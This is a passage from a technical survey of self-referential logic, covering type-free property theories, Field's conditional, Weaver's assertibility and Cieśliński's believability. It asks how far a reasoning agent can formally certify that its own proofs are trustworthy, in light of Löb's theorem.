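Requiring evidence for each claim doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *A Friedman–Sheard-style Theory for Classical Realisability*, Hayashi and Leigh (2025) replace "A is true" with a relation between A and a number that codes a computational verification of A. They prove their theory sound by the same argument from late rounds of revision, but they also find a phenomenon resembling ω-inconsistency.

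Other recent work keeps the naive principle and gives up classical logic. *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) applies the principle only to meaningful sentences and argues for intuitionistic logic, in which A ∨ ¬A is not a general law. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) proves that such a system is consistent. The restriction to meaningful sentences is essential because the unrestricted principle is inconsistent in intuitionistic logic too.

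### FS on the checklist

| Demand | FS | FS without the axioms for "every" and "some" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One sentence | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Covers the agent's own theory | No, the agent refutes the claim | No, by Gödel's theorem |
| 3. No contradiction | Met, until the agent adds the claim about its own proofs | Met |
| 4. No false arithmetic or ω-inconsistency | Arithmetic correct, but ω-inconsistent | Met |
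| 5. Weaver's four situations | Resolved only for weaker theories | Resolved only for weaker theories, and only with an added axiom |
| 6. Ordinary reasoning | Classical | Classical, but true instances don't guarantee a true generalisation |

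## Theories in which a property may apply to itself

An agent endorses standards as well as sentences. For example, it might accept a program only if a second program has checked a proof that the first is safe, and it can then ask whether that standard is good. Bealer and Mönnich argue in *Property Theories* (2003) that an acceptable comprehensive theory of the world must account for its own acceptability. A reflective agent should likewise be able to ask whether its standard of trustworthiness is itself trustworthy.

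People apply concepts in this way without noticing. In one of Bealer and Mönnich's examples, somebody says, "I believe many things," and a friend replies that this remark is one of the things the friend believes. The reply makes sense only if "believe" has the same meaning in it as in the remark. A theory with levels needs a different verb for each level, and Bealer and Mönnich object that nobody could learn a language with infinitely many unrelated basic verbs.

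Some properties apply to themselves and others do not. Plato held that justice is just, as Ellerman (2014) recalls in *On Self-Predicative Universals in Category Theory*, but humanity is not human. Ellerman traces the paradoxes to theories that allow both cases, since we can then ask whether the property of not applying to itself applies to itself. Standard set theory avoids the paradoxes because no set is a member of itself. Ellerman finds the opposite extreme in category theory, where the object that represents a property always has that property. But an agent that wants to test its standard by that same standard needs a theory in which the standard could either pass or fail.

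### The two halves of comprehension

Let ⟨x : A(x)⟩ be the property of being an x such that A(x). Field (2026), in *Propositions, Properties, and Paradox*, splits property comprehension into two principles:

- Existence: for every formula A(x) of the language, there is a property ⟨x : A(x)⟩.
- Transparency: for every b, b has ⟨x : A(x)⟩ if and only if A(b).

Russell's argument requires only one instance of existence and one of transparency. Let A(x) be "x does not have x". Existence gives the property r = ⟨x : x does not have x⟩, and transparency, with r in place of b, implies that r has r if and only if r does not have r.

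A natural repair is to keep every instance of comprehension that is consistent by itself. Šujan describes a kind of condition that defeats this plan. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the new signalling program is safe, and consider this condition on x:

Either the program is safe and x is a block, or the program is unsafe and x does not have x.

If the program were unsafe, this condition would be Russell's condition. An agent that accepts the corresponding property can therefore prove that the program is safe. If we swap "safe" and "unsafe" in the condition, the agent can prove that the program is unsafe. Each instance on its own is consistent with what the agent knows, so the plan admits both, but together they are contradictory.

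Field also thinks that existence is the wrong principle to restrict. Grelling's word "heterological" describes predicates that are not true of themselves, and the predicate "is heterological or a blue balloon" surely applies to blue balloons. If a predicate can be true of something only by expressing a property, this one must express a property. But it is hard to see what that property could be if there is no property of not applying to oneself. Field concludes that a designer who wants to keep classical logic should restrict transparency instead.

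### Turning a theory of truth into a theory of properties

A designer who already has a theory of truth can get a theory of properties from it. Let ⟨x : A(x)⟩ be the code number of the formula A(x), and define

n has p: the sentence that results from putting the numeral for n into the formula with code p is true.

Transparency then becomes T⌜A(n)⌝ ↔ A(n), the naive principle for truth. Properties are numbers here, so we can apply a formula to its own number. Doing this for r gives "r does not have r", which is equivalent to its own untruth and is therefore a liar sentence.

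The definition covers only things that have names. To cover unnamed blocks, the designer needs the relation "is true of" between formulas and objects, which raises the same problems. Field, Lederman and Øgaard (2014), in *Prospects for a Naïve Theory of Classes*, say that finding a logic for naive properties is essentially the same project as finding one for naive truth.

Frege wanted an object to represent each concept, with two concepts sharing an object exactly when they apply to the same things. *Fregean Abstraction in Zermelo-Fraenkel Set Theory* (Hamkins 2022) shows that standard set theory can provide such objects for all its definable classes. Each object is, roughly, the first formula, in a fixed list, that defines the class, together with the sets that the formula mentions. But set theory cannot express "x falls under the concept that y represents", because this relation would yield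 a definition of truth. Similarly, an agent can safely name each of its standards, but problems arise if it also has a general relation of meeting the standard that a name stands for.

A designer cannot avoid the liar paradox by allowing properties but no names for sentences, because Field constructs a liar from properties alone, without arithmetic. Let p be any property of propositions, and let s be the property that a property q has exactly when the proposition that q has q has the property p. Then the proposition that s has s is equivalent to the claim that this proposition has p. If p is the property of not being true, the proposition is equivalent to the claim that it is not true.

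### Russell's property in a partial theory

Each type-free theory of truth now gives a theory of properties. Under the Friedman–Sheard rules, for instance, an agent that has proved A(b) may infer that b has the property ⟨x : A(x)⟩, and vice versa, but it may not make either inference under an assumption. Like the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth, the resulting theory of properties is ω-inconsistent by McGee's theorem.

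Kripke's rounds also work for properties. Field's version starts with "x has y" undefined when y is a property and false when y is not, since nothing can have a block as a property. The table shows whether four things have r.

| Round | The dotted block | ⟨x : x is a block⟩ | ⟨x : x is a property⟩ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| 2 | True | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
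| 3 | True | True | False | Undefined |
| Later | True | True | False | Undefined |

The property of being a block isn't a block, so it doesn't have itself, and in the third round it comes to have Russell's property r, the property of not having itself. The property of being a property does have itself, so it lacks r. Only the question of whether r has r stays open forever. The agent can keep r and use it normally in almost every other case.

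### Four restricted systems

Peter Aczel introduced Frege structures in 1980, and Raymond Turner later gave axioms for properties and propositions in the same style. Bealer's book *Quality and Concept* appeared in 1982, Feferman's system in 1984, and Nino Cocchiarella's main systems also in the 1980s. All of these theories keep classical logic, at least for ordinary statements, and limit comprehension in different ways.

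| System | Comprehension principle | Russell's property |
|---|---|---|
| Aczel, Turner | b has ⟨x : A(x)⟩ exactly when A(b), provided that A(x) is a proposition for every x | "r has r" is not a proposition |
| Feferman | b has ⟨x : A(x)⟩ exactly when A(b), provided that A(x) never negates "has" or "fails to have" | r neither has r nor fails to have it |
| Bealer | Every formula defines a property, but transparency has exceptions | r exists, but transparency fails for it |
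| Cocchiarella | A stratified formula defines a property that can have properties | r does not exist, or no object represents it |

In a Frege structure, we can apply any object to any object, including itself. Applying ⟨x : A(x)⟩ to b always gives the object A(b), but only some objects are propositions, and only propositions obey the usual laws for "not" and "or". If r is ⟨x : x does not apply to itself⟩, then applying r to itself gives an object identical to its own negation. This object is not a proposition, because if it were, it would be true exactly when it was not true.

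However, the agent cannot always ask whether something is a proposition, because "x is a proposition" is not always a proposition. Suppose it were, and let s be the property ⟨x : if "x has x" is a proposition, then x does not have x⟩. In Aczel's system, "if B, then C" is a proposition when B is a proposition and C is one on the assumption that B is true. The conditional that defines "s has s" would meet this requirement, so "s has s" would be a proposition. It would then be true exactly when it is untrue, which is the revenge problem for truth-value gaps in a form that applies to properties.

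Gennaro Chierchia and Turner applied type-free property theory to English sentences such as "Being fun is fun", where "fun" is a predicate and "being fun" is a name for the same property. Cocchiarella's systems also turn predicates into names. One system allows only stratified conditions to define properties. Another allows every condition, including Russell's, to define a concept, but some concepts have no object to represent them. In that system, an agent could use "trustworthy" as a predicate and still have nothing to refer to when it asks whether trustworthiness is trustworthy.

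Feferman treats "fails to have" as a second relation, separate from "does not have". In KF's terms, b fails to have ⟨x : A(x)⟩ when ¬A(b) is true. The closest analogue of Russell's property is ⟨x : x fails to have x⟩, which has itself exactly when it fails to have itself. If nothing can both have and fail to have a property, then this property neither has itself nor fails to have itself, and there is no contradiction.

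Bealer develops a logic of properties before adding any relation of having them. In this logic, the agent can name the property of being trustworthy and say that someone is contemplating it. Bealer and Mönnich report that the logic is complete, meaning that it proves every valid formula. The paradoxes appear only when the relation of having a property is added, and Bealer and Mönnich don't think anyone has found a satisfactory solution to them. They add that type-free theories of having properties all yield rather weak mathematics.

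### Field's conditional

Field's *The Consistency of the Naive Theory of Properties* (2004) keeps existence and transparency for every formula by changing the logic. The partial theory above almost does this already, because "b has ⟨x : A(x)⟩" and A(b) always have the same value. But in Kleene's tables, a conditional between two undefined sentences is undefined. The agent can replace "r has r" with "r does not have r" wherever it occurs, but it can't assert that the two are equivalent, or even that if r has r, then r has r.

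Field therefore adds a new conditional, →, and works out its values by combining Kripke's rounds with revision. The values are 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for undefined.

1. Give every sentence of the form A → B the value ½.
2. Run Kripke's rounds until they reach a fixed point, holding the values of these conditionals constant.
3. Give A → B the value 1 if A's value at the fixed point is no greater than B's, and 0 if it is greater. Return to step 2.
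4. After infinitely many repetitions, keep the values of the conditionals that have settled, reset the others to ½, and continue.

The agent may assert any sentence whose value eventually settles on 1. These sentences now include "If r has r, then r has r" and every instance of transparency.

Curry's argument is the harder test. *Problems for Naïve Property Theories* (2009) illustrates it with the property of being such that "if x instantiates x then I'm a monkey's uncle". Let F be any plainly false sentence, such as 0 = 1, let c be the property ⟨x : (x has x) → F⟩, and let K be the sentence "c has c". By transparency, K always has the same value as K → F.

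| Sentence | Start | 1st repetition | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | After infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| K → F | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| K → (K → F) | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent may assert K → (K → F) because it follows from transparency. Curry's argument then uses contraction to reach K → F, but K → F never settles, so contraction is invalid. Modus ponens remains valid, because B must settle on 1 whenever A and A → B both do.

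Besides losing contraction, the agent can no longer always turn a derivation of B from A into a proof of A → B. If it assumes K, it can infer K → F by transparency and then F by modus ponens. If it could then drop the assumption and conclude K → F, it could infer K by transparency, and then F. It also cannot assert "c has c or c does not have c". For sentences that always have the value 0 or 1, the new conditional agrees with the classical one, so reasoning about blocks and signals doesn't change.

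The choice of conditional matters especially for the self-trust claim, because the claim is about *every* sentence or standard of a certain kind. "Every standard I use is trustworthy" means that, for any standard, if I use it, then it is trustworthy. The best conditional for such generalisations may not be the best one for an ordinary "if", so Field uses two in *Indicative Conditionals, Restricted Quantification, and Naive Truth*. The choice of conditional can also bring back an old defect, ω-inconsistency. Field and colleagues note that naive property theory has this defect in a logic due to Jan Łukasiewicz, whose sentences can take any value between 0 and 1.

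### Why a standard is not a set

Bealer and Mönnich use an argument of Aczel's to show that a type-free theory with full comprehension must allow different properties to apply to exactly the same things. Let F again be a false proposition, and suppose that identity statements are always true or false. Let q be the property of being an x such that the proposition that x has x is identical to F, and let Q be the proposition that q has q. By comprehension, Q is true exactly when Q is identical to F.

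1. Suppose Q is true. Then Q is identical to F, which is false. So Q is not true.
2. Q is therefore false, and so Q is not identical to F.
3. Extensionality, applied to propositions, implies that there is only one false proposition. Then Q is identical to F after all, which contradicts line 2.

Without extensionality, the argument stops at line 2. Q and F are different propositions that are both false, which is not a problem. Field reaches a similar result for propositions that are false in every possible world.

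Field and colleagues examine what happens if we require extensionality and treat properties as classes. Ross Brady proved that a weak form of extensionality is consistent with full comprehension, but only for conditionals that Field and colleagues consider too weak for reasoning about classes. They prove an impossibility result that leaves little hope of doing much better.

The distinction between sets and properties has practical consequences for standards of trust. Suppose one standard is "appears on a list of twelve programs that engineers have proved safe", another is "passes a new automatic checker", and the checker happens to pass exactly those twelve programs. If the standards are treated as sets, they are identical, and the agent could not count one as well supported and the other as untested. Treating them as properties keeps them distinct, so the agent can have evidence about one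 that it lacks about the other.

One must also choose how finely to distinguish standards. Bealer and Mönnich describe one logic that treats properties as identical whenever they necessarily apply to the same things, and another that treats them as identical only if they have the same definition. An agent that cares how a checker reaches its verdicts needs the second logic, because two checkers could necessarily agree on every program even though only one has a correctness proof the agent can follow.

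### Does the standard of trustworthiness meet itself?

We can now write down a standard and find out. Call a standard trustworthy if every program that meets it is safe and every standard that meets it is trustworthy. The second clause is there because an agent may use its standards to choose further standards. With any property allowed as a standard, and t for trustworthiness, s has t exactly when

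- s is a property;
- every program that has s is safe; and
- every property that has s has t.

The definition of t mentions t, but a version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a free variable supplies a formula that fits the definition. A type-free theory lets us treat this formula as a property and substitute t itself for s. The first clause then holds because t is a property. The second holds because no program is a property, so no program has t. This leaves "every property that has t has t", which sounds like a logical truth.

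The status of the sentence "every property that has t has t" depends on the theory. In Kripke's least fixed point, it amounts to "every property either lacks t or has t". Since t is itself a property, the sentence can get a value only if it is already settled whether t has t, so it never gets one.

Feferman's theory can express the result of this failure. In that theory, t has t exactly when every property either has t or fails to have it. A counterexample is the property of being some particular unsafe program while r has r. Because "r has r" is unsettled, it is also unsettled whether the unsafe program has this property, and the property neither has t nor fails to have it. The agent can therefore prove that t does not have t, and it can also prove that t does not *fail* to have t.

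An agent using Field's conditional can assert "if u has t, then u has t" for every u, so it can prove that t has t. An agent with the Friedman–Sheard rules can prove this too, since the remaining clause is a theorem of classical logic. In Cocchiarella's stratified systems, the question of whether t has t doesn't arise, because the definition of t isn't stratified and no axiom provides t.

Even a proof that t has t would be poor evidence that t is a good standard. If "unsafe" replaces "safe" in the definition, a standard qualifies only if every program that meets it is unsafe. No program has this new property either, and the remaining clause is still trivial, so this perverse standard also meets itself by the same reasoning.

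The useful question is whether the standard the agent actually applies to programs has t. Suppose the railway machine reasons in S and accepts a program exactly when S proves it safe. To show that this standard has t, the machine has to prove in S that if S proves a program safe, then the program is safe. This gives an instance of release for each program, so by Löb's theorem S proves every program safe, including the unsafe ones. Allowing properties to apply to themselves does not remove this obstacle, and neither does adding a new conditional, because the claims about proofs and safety are ordinary arithmetic, and all these theories use classical logic for arithmetic.

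### Self-applying properties on the checklist

| Demand | Frege structures and Turner | Feferman | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One sentence | Yes, for standards and sentences | Yes, for both | Yes, for both |
| 2. Covers the agent's own theory | No, by Löb's theorem | No, by Löb's theorem | No, by Löb's theorem |
| 3. No contradiction | Met | As in KF, fails inside "has" once the agent adds the claim | Met |
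| 4. No false arithmetic or ω-inconsistency | Met | Met | Met, since the construction leaves the ordinary numbers unchanged |
| 5. Weaver's four situations | Resolved only for weaker theories | Resolved only for weaker theories | Resolved only for weaker theories |
| 6. Ordinary reasoning | Classical, once the agent has shown that it is dealing with propositions | Classical, but "does not have" differs from "fails to have" | Contraction and proof by assumption fail for some sentences about properties |

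## Replacing truth by assertibility or believability

In each of the theories of truth or properties, "A is true" is equivalent to A when A is a sentence of arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem a consistent agent cannot prove that every arithmetical sentence it proves is true. In 2013 Weaver proposed that the agent call its theorems *assertible* instead of true, meaning that each has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics, such a justification is a proof in the informal sense, an argument that rationally compels us to accept its conclusion, whether or not it belongs to a particular formal system.

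### Axioms for assertibility

Let Assert⌜A⌝ mean that A is assertible. Weaver's principles apply to all sentences, including those that contain Assert.

| Principle | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Or | Assert⌜A ∨ B⌝ ↔ (Assert⌜A⌝ ∨ Assert⌜B⌝) |
| And | Assert⌜A ∧ B⌝ ↔ (Assert⌜A⌝ ∧ Assert⌜B⌝) |
| Some | ∃n Assert⌜A(n)⌝ → Assert⌜∃n A(n)⌝ |
| Every | ∀n Assert⌜A(n)⌝ ↔ Assert⌜∀n A(n)⌝ |
| Distribution | Assert⌜A → B⌝ → (Assert⌜A⌝ → Assert⌜B⌝) |
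| Capture | A → Assert⌜A⌝ |

Weaver leaves out release because of the circularity described earlier. Capture was absurd for a robot that hadn't looked at the table, but it is more plausible here because the agent doesn't need to have the justification itself. In a 2025 paper, Weaver compares capture to the philosopher Michael Dummett's principle that any true statement can, in principle, be known to be true.

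The logic is intuitionistic. An agent can still prove ¬A by deriving a contradiction from A, but a refutation of ¬A proves only ¬¬A, which doesn't imply A. For sentences of pure arithmetic, the designer can add every instance of A ∨ ¬A as an axiom, so arithmetic stays classical. Weaver doubts that A ∨ ¬A holds for sentences about assertibility. If each of two supposed proofs depends on the validity of the other, there may be no fact about whether either is valid.

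### The sentence "I am not assertible"

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". The agent can refute it.

1. L ↔ ¬Assert⌜L⌝, by the diagonal lemma.
2. ¬L, because L would imply ¬Assert⌜L⌝ by line 1 and Assert⌜L⌝ by capture.
3. Assert⌜¬L⌝, from line 2 by capture.
4. ¬¬Assert⌜L⌝, from lines 1 and 2.
5. Assert⌜L⌝ → Assert⌜0 = 1⌝, from line 3 by distribution, since ¬L is short for L → 0 = 1.

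These lines contain no contradiction, but adding either of the missing principles would cause trouble. Release would give Assert⌜L⌝ → L, which together with line 2 implies ¬Assert⌜L⌝, contradicting line 4. Excluded middle would give Assert⌜L⌝ ∨ ¬Assert⌜L⌝. Line 4 rules out the second alternative, so L would be assertible, and by line 5 so would 0 = 1. The theory would remain consistent, but the agent would have to call a contradiction assertible.

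### How the system certifies its own theorems

Weaver starts with a theory S in the language of arithmetic that extends Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. The main axioms of the enlarged system, S⁺, are the axioms of S, the six principles for Assert, and logic and induction for the whole language. S⁺ has one more axiom, the *jump axiom*, which states that every main axiom is assertible.

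S⁺ can then prove that everything provable in S⁺ is assertible:

∀x (Prov(x) → Assert(x))

1. Every main axiom is assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is itself assertible, by capture.
3. If A and A → B are assertible, so is B, by distribution. The principle for "every" extends this to steps that involve general statements.
4. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem is assertible.

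The earlier attempts failed because their added axioms didn't cover proofs that used those axioms. Line 2 solves this problem. Here capture covers the jump axiom, so no further axiom is needed.

The agent can also prove in S⁺ that "S⁺ is consistent" is assertible. Like the machine awaiting service, it can prove that, for each number g, S⁺ proves that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Each of these statements about g is therefore assertible, and by the principle for "every", so is their generalisation, which says that S⁺ is consistent. This result doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the agent would need release to conclude from it that S⁺ is consistent.

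S⁺ also lacks the weaker rule that allows inferring A from a proof of Assert⌜A⌝. Weaver accepts this rule in other systems but omits it here because it complicates the result. If a proof of A used the rule k times, the agent could conclude only a statement with k + 1 layers of assertibility. For k = 1, that statement is "it is assertible that A is assertible".

### Why a sound base yields no false arithmetic

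Suppose that S is sound. Weaver proves that S⁺ then has no false arithmetical theorems. S⁺ also never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on. The proof rejects sentences in stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, by these rules:

- Reject every false equation at every stage.
- Reject Assert⌜A⌝ if the previous stage rejected A. Stage 0 rejects no sentence of this form.
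- Reject A ∧ B if either part is rejected, and A ∨ B if both are.
- Reject ∀n A(n) if some instance is rejected, and ∃n A(n) if all are.
- Reject A → B if this stage or an earlier one rejects B without rejecting A.

Later stages never restore a rejected sentence. The table applies the rules to a few examples.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 1 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
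| Assert⌜0 = 1⌝ | Not rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Assert⌜Assert⌜0 = 1⌝⌝ | Not rejected | Not rejected | Rejected |
| Capture: 0 = 1 → Assert⌜0 = 1⌝ | Not rejected | Not rejected | Not rejected |
| Release: Assert⌜0 = 1⌝ → 0 = 1 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Excluded middle: Assert⌜0 = 1⌝ ∨ ¬Assert⌜0 = 1⌝ | Not rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

No stage rejects an axiom of S⁺. Modus ponens can't introduce a rejected sentence either, because if some stage rejects B, then some stage rejects either A or A → B. So no stage rejects a theorem. For every false sentence A of arithmetic, stage 0 rejects A, stage 1 rejects Assert⌜A⌝, stage 2 rejects Assert⌜Assert⌜A⌝⌝, and so on. S⁺ therefore can't prove any of these sentences.

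The same construction rules out ω-inconsistency. If S⁺ proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, no stage rejects any of them, so no stage rejects ∀n A(n). Stage 0 therefore rejects ¬∀n A(n), and S⁺ cannot prove it.

### A consistent agent that certifies 0 = 1

Consistency of S is not enough. Let S be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. S⁺ is still consistent, because we can interpret Assert as applying to every sentence. But S⁺ proves that Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1, and therefore that S⁺ does too. By its certificate, S⁺ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since 0 = 1 implies everything, the agent can prove that any given sentence is assertible.

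This agent, too, proves that all its theorems and its own consistency are assertible. The certificate therefore can't help a designer tell a sound agent from an unsound one. As with Willard's "I am consistent" axiom, the evidence has to come from outside the system.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver connects assertibility to action with the *box rule*, named after the box he uses as a symbol for "assertible". If A licenses an action, then Assert⌜A⌝ licenses it too. With this rule, the machine can act in all four situations where it was stuck.

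| Situation | What the machine has proved | Why it may act |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's report | Prov⌜A⌝ | Everything provable is assertible, so Assert⌜A⌝ follows. |
| The proof that is too long to write | Prov⌜A⌝ | Assert⌜A⌝ follows in the same way. |
| Going into service | ∀n Prov⌜A(n)⌝ | Every instance is assertible, so ∀n A(n) is too. |
| The damaged record | A ∨ Prov⌜A⌝ | A implies Assert⌜A⌝ by capture, and Prov⌜A⌝ implies it by the certificate. |

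In all four cases, Prov means provability in S⁺, the machine's own theory. The earlier logics could resolve them only for proofs in weaker theories.

The rule also avoids the mistake of deleting "it is provable that" wherever it occurs, which turned a theorem of Peano arithmetic into the falsehood "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1". To act on that falsehood under the box rule, the machine would have to prove that the whole conditional is assertible. It can't derive this from the original theorem, because provability implies assertibility but not the reverse, and no principle lets it move "if" inside Assert.

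If S is sound, the rule never licenses an action based on a false arithmetical sentence, because S⁺ never proves that such a sentence is assertible. With the unsound S just described, the rule licenses every action that any sentence would license, so the machine could install an unsafe signalling program.

### Can a falsehood be assertible?

An obvious objection is that the agent has certified its theorems in a sense that doesn't imply they are true. The argument about L strengthens this objection. By line 4, L is not unassertible, and by line 5, if L is assertible, so is 0 = 1. The agent can therefore prove ¬¬Assert⌜0 = 1⌝, which refutes the claim that contradictions are unassertible.

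A designer who reasons classically about assertibility must conclude from this that 0 = 1 is assertible, and then that every sentence is. The certificate "Everything I prove is assertible" would then be trivially true. It is informative only to someone who accepts that "A is assertible" need not be definitely true or false.

Weaver accepts this consequence in the 2025 paper. Read constructively, ¬¬Assert⌜0 = 1⌝ means that we can't rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible, and for Weaver this is why release should not be an axiom. Suppose we justify release by the seemingly obvious principle that no rationally compelling argument could establish a falsehood, and then use release in arguments that we find compelling. We would then be relying on the principle to trust arguments that depend on it, which Weaver compares to "having an axiom system that affirms its own consistency".

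Weaver grants that a constructive proof of Assert⌜A⌝ ought to supply a proof of A, so an agent should sometimes be able to infer A from Assert⌜A⌝. But a rule that always allowed this inference would face the same charge of circularity, because it assumes that every compelling proof of Assert⌜A⌝ does supply a proof of A.

This explains why the agent should not assert release, but not why it may install a program after proving only that "the program is safe" is assertible. The argument in stages justifies this, but it assumes that S is sound. S⁺ cannot carry out the argument, because it would then prove its own consistency. A designer who believes that S is sound has good reason to build in the box rule, but the agent follows the rule without being able to justify it. Trust therefore still comes from outside the logic, but it now extends to proofs in which the agent relies on its own certificate.

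Weaver's 2025 system also has predicates for truth and meaningfulness. If A is meaningful, then T⌜A⌝ ↔ A is assertible. The system proves that the ordinary liar sentence is not meaningless, but also that if it is meaningful, then 0 = 1 is assertible. Whenever the system proves a theorem, it also proves that the theorem is assertible and true. But its language has no variables, so an agent using the system cannot state that all the system's theorems are true.

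### Reasons that are normally good enough

In *The Epistemic Lightness of Truth* (2017), Cieśliński uses a weaker standard than perfect justification. A sentence is *believable* if there is a reason to accept it that suffices unless there are reasons against the sentence. A proof in a theory we accept is such a reason.

Let Bel⌜A⌝ mean that A is believable, and let K be the theory the agent starts with. Cieśliński keeps classical logic and adds two axioms and two rules:

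- Everything that K proves is believable.
- If A → B and A are both believable, so is B.
- From a proof of A, infer Bel⌜A⌝.
- From a proof of ∀n Bel⌜A(n)⌝, infer Bel⌜∀n A(n)⌝.

The last rule resembles Weaver's principle for "every", but it applies only once the agent has *proved* that all the instances are believable. Without such a proof, there might be a different good reason to believe each instance but no single reason to believe the generalisation.

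These principles lead from K to uniform reflection for K. Let φ(n) be any formula about numbers.

1. For each p and n, K proves "if p is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)", by checking p. The agent can prove that K does this in every case.
2. All these conditionals are therefore believable, by the first axiom.
3. "For all p and n, if p is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" is believable, by the last rule. This is uniform reflection for φ.
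4. The agent knows of no reason to reject this principle, so it accepts it.

The agent has proved only that the principle is believable. Line 4 is a decision to accept it, not another step in the proof. If the railway machine may act on such decisions, this resolves all four situations for proofs in K. With the damaged record, for example, the machine has proved A ∨ Prov⌜A⌝, so this disjunction is believable. By line 3, Prov⌜A⌝ → A is believable too, and A follows by distribution.

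Cieśliński proves that this procedure is safe if K does not mention believability and can be interpreted as a theory about the ordinary numbers. All the sentences that the agent can prove believable then have such an interpretation too. If K is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, both the consistency and the inconsistency of Peano arithmetic are believable. The agent then has a reason against reflection, so line 4 no longer applies, but the box rule has no such exception. The Friedman–Sheard theory FS also leads to a contradiction among believable sentences, since it proves each step in McGee's series and proves that some step is not true.

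If two contradictory sentences are believable, every sentence is. The agent must then use something outside the theory to decide what to accept, and Cieśliński leaves the general rules for this open. In *Reflecting on believability*, Głowacki and Łełyk (2024) conclude that formal results favour Cieśliński's approach over its main competitors, but they doubt that the approach supports his larger claim that truth is an "epistemically light" notion.

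### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

The decision in line 4 bears on an older dispute about implicit commitment. Many logicians hold that accepting a theory commits you to its soundness, even though the theory can't prove it. Głowacki and Łełyk distinguish a stronger version of this thesis, on which we are obliged to accept the reflection principles, from a weaker one, on which we are only entitled to accept them.

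Jeffrey Ketland argued that a reflection principle needs a proof, and that a suitable theory of truth can supply one by showing that the theory's axioms are true and its rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem is true. Neil Tennant replied that the principle only expresses a commitment we already have and needs no further justification. Ketland objected that reflecting on our practice shows only that we are ready to accept every theorem of the theory, and a theorem we accept might still be false.

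Horsten and Leigh (2017), in *Truth is Simple*, defend the weaker version by comparing reflection with memory. We are entitled to rely on our memories even though we can't justify this without relying on memory. The reliability of memory is not itself something we remember. Likewise, someone who is justified in accepting a theory and understands its provability predicate may accept reflection for it without an argument. The entitlement depends on how the person accepts the theory. Someone who accepts it only as a consistent tool is entitled to its consistency statement but not to release.

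Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, finds such claims too bold. One counterexample is again Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, since adding this theory's own consistency statement produces a contradiction. Horsten and Leigh can reply that nobody is justified in accepting that theory, so nobody is entitled to reflection for it. But Halbach requires that whoever accepts a theory be able to check any condition placed on it. He adds that soundness proofs are not trivial, since logicians have made serious mistakes even in stating their rules of inference. He would not accept an appeal to entitlement in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam.

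Halbach's requirement seems right for the designer of an agent. An agent with an unsound theory could believe just as firmly as one with a sound theory that it is entitled to trust itself, so the designer cannot use the appeal to entitlement to distinguish them.

An agent's commitments may also depend on how its designer writes down the axioms, even when the theorems stay the same. Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), derive uniform reflection from the two assumptions described earlier, about translating proofs and generalising over axioms. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic, for each number n, the axiom that no proof with a code up to n derives a contradiction in Z₂, a much stronger theory. If Z₂ is consistent, Peano arithmetic already proves each of these axioms, so there are no new theorems. But because every instance is now an axiom, anyone who accepts the list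 is committed to the generalisation that Z₂ is consistent.

Nicolai and Mario Piazza separate a fixed core of commitment, which includes the truth of the axioms, from a part that depends on why someone accepts the theory. Reflection principles may or may not belong to the second part. On this view, an agent's axioms alone don't determine how far it should trust its own proofs.

Horsten and Leigh acknowledge that even if the agent is entitled to reflection for its theory, it has to reflect again after each step up the tower of theories. Implicit commitment can justify every step, but it never gives the agent a principle that covers the theory it is using.

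### Assertibility and believability on the checklist

| Demand | Assertibility (Weaver) | Believability (Cieśliński) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One sentence | Yes, with "assertible" in place of "true" | Yes, with "believable" in place of "true" |
| 2. Covers the agent's own theory | Yes | No, the general axiom covers only the base theory |
| 3. No contradiction | Met if the base theory is sound, but the agent cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible | Met if the base theory fits the ordinary numbers |
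| 4. No false arithmetic or ω-inconsistency | Met if the base theory is sound | Met if the base theory is sound and fits the ordinary numbers |
| 5. Weaver's four situations | Resolved by the box rule, even for the agent's own theory | Resolved for proofs in the base theory, unless there are reasons against the conclusion |
| 6. Ordinary reasoning | Classical for arithmetic, intuitionistic for sentences about assertibility | Classical |

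## Stating self-trust in probabilities

An agent with degrees of belief can accept a reflection principle to a degree. It could give a probability of 0.999 to "if I can prove that this program is safe, then it is safe", and install the program on that basis, much as engineers approve bridges without being certain of every calculation. Probabilities also leave more room for paradoxical sentences. In classical logic the liar sentence has to be true or false, but its probability can be anything between 0 and 1. Löb's proof also needs exact introspection, which an agent lacks if it knows its own probabilities only approximately.

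Let P(A) be the probability that the agent gives to A, and let P⌜A⌝ be the term in the agent's own language that is meant to denote this number. P is *coherent* if we can spread a total weight of 1 over the interpretations of the language so that each P(A) is the weight of those in which A is true. Contradictions then have probability 0 and logical truths probability 1.

### Certainty is no safer than belief

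Replacing "endorsed" with "has probability 1" achieves little by itself. Cieśliński and colleagues give axioms for a probability predicate that applies to sentences about probability. The axioms include necessitation, so whatever the agent proves has probability 1, but not release, because an agent can reasonably be certain of an observation that turns out to be wrong. The theory is consistent if the axioms require only finite additivity.

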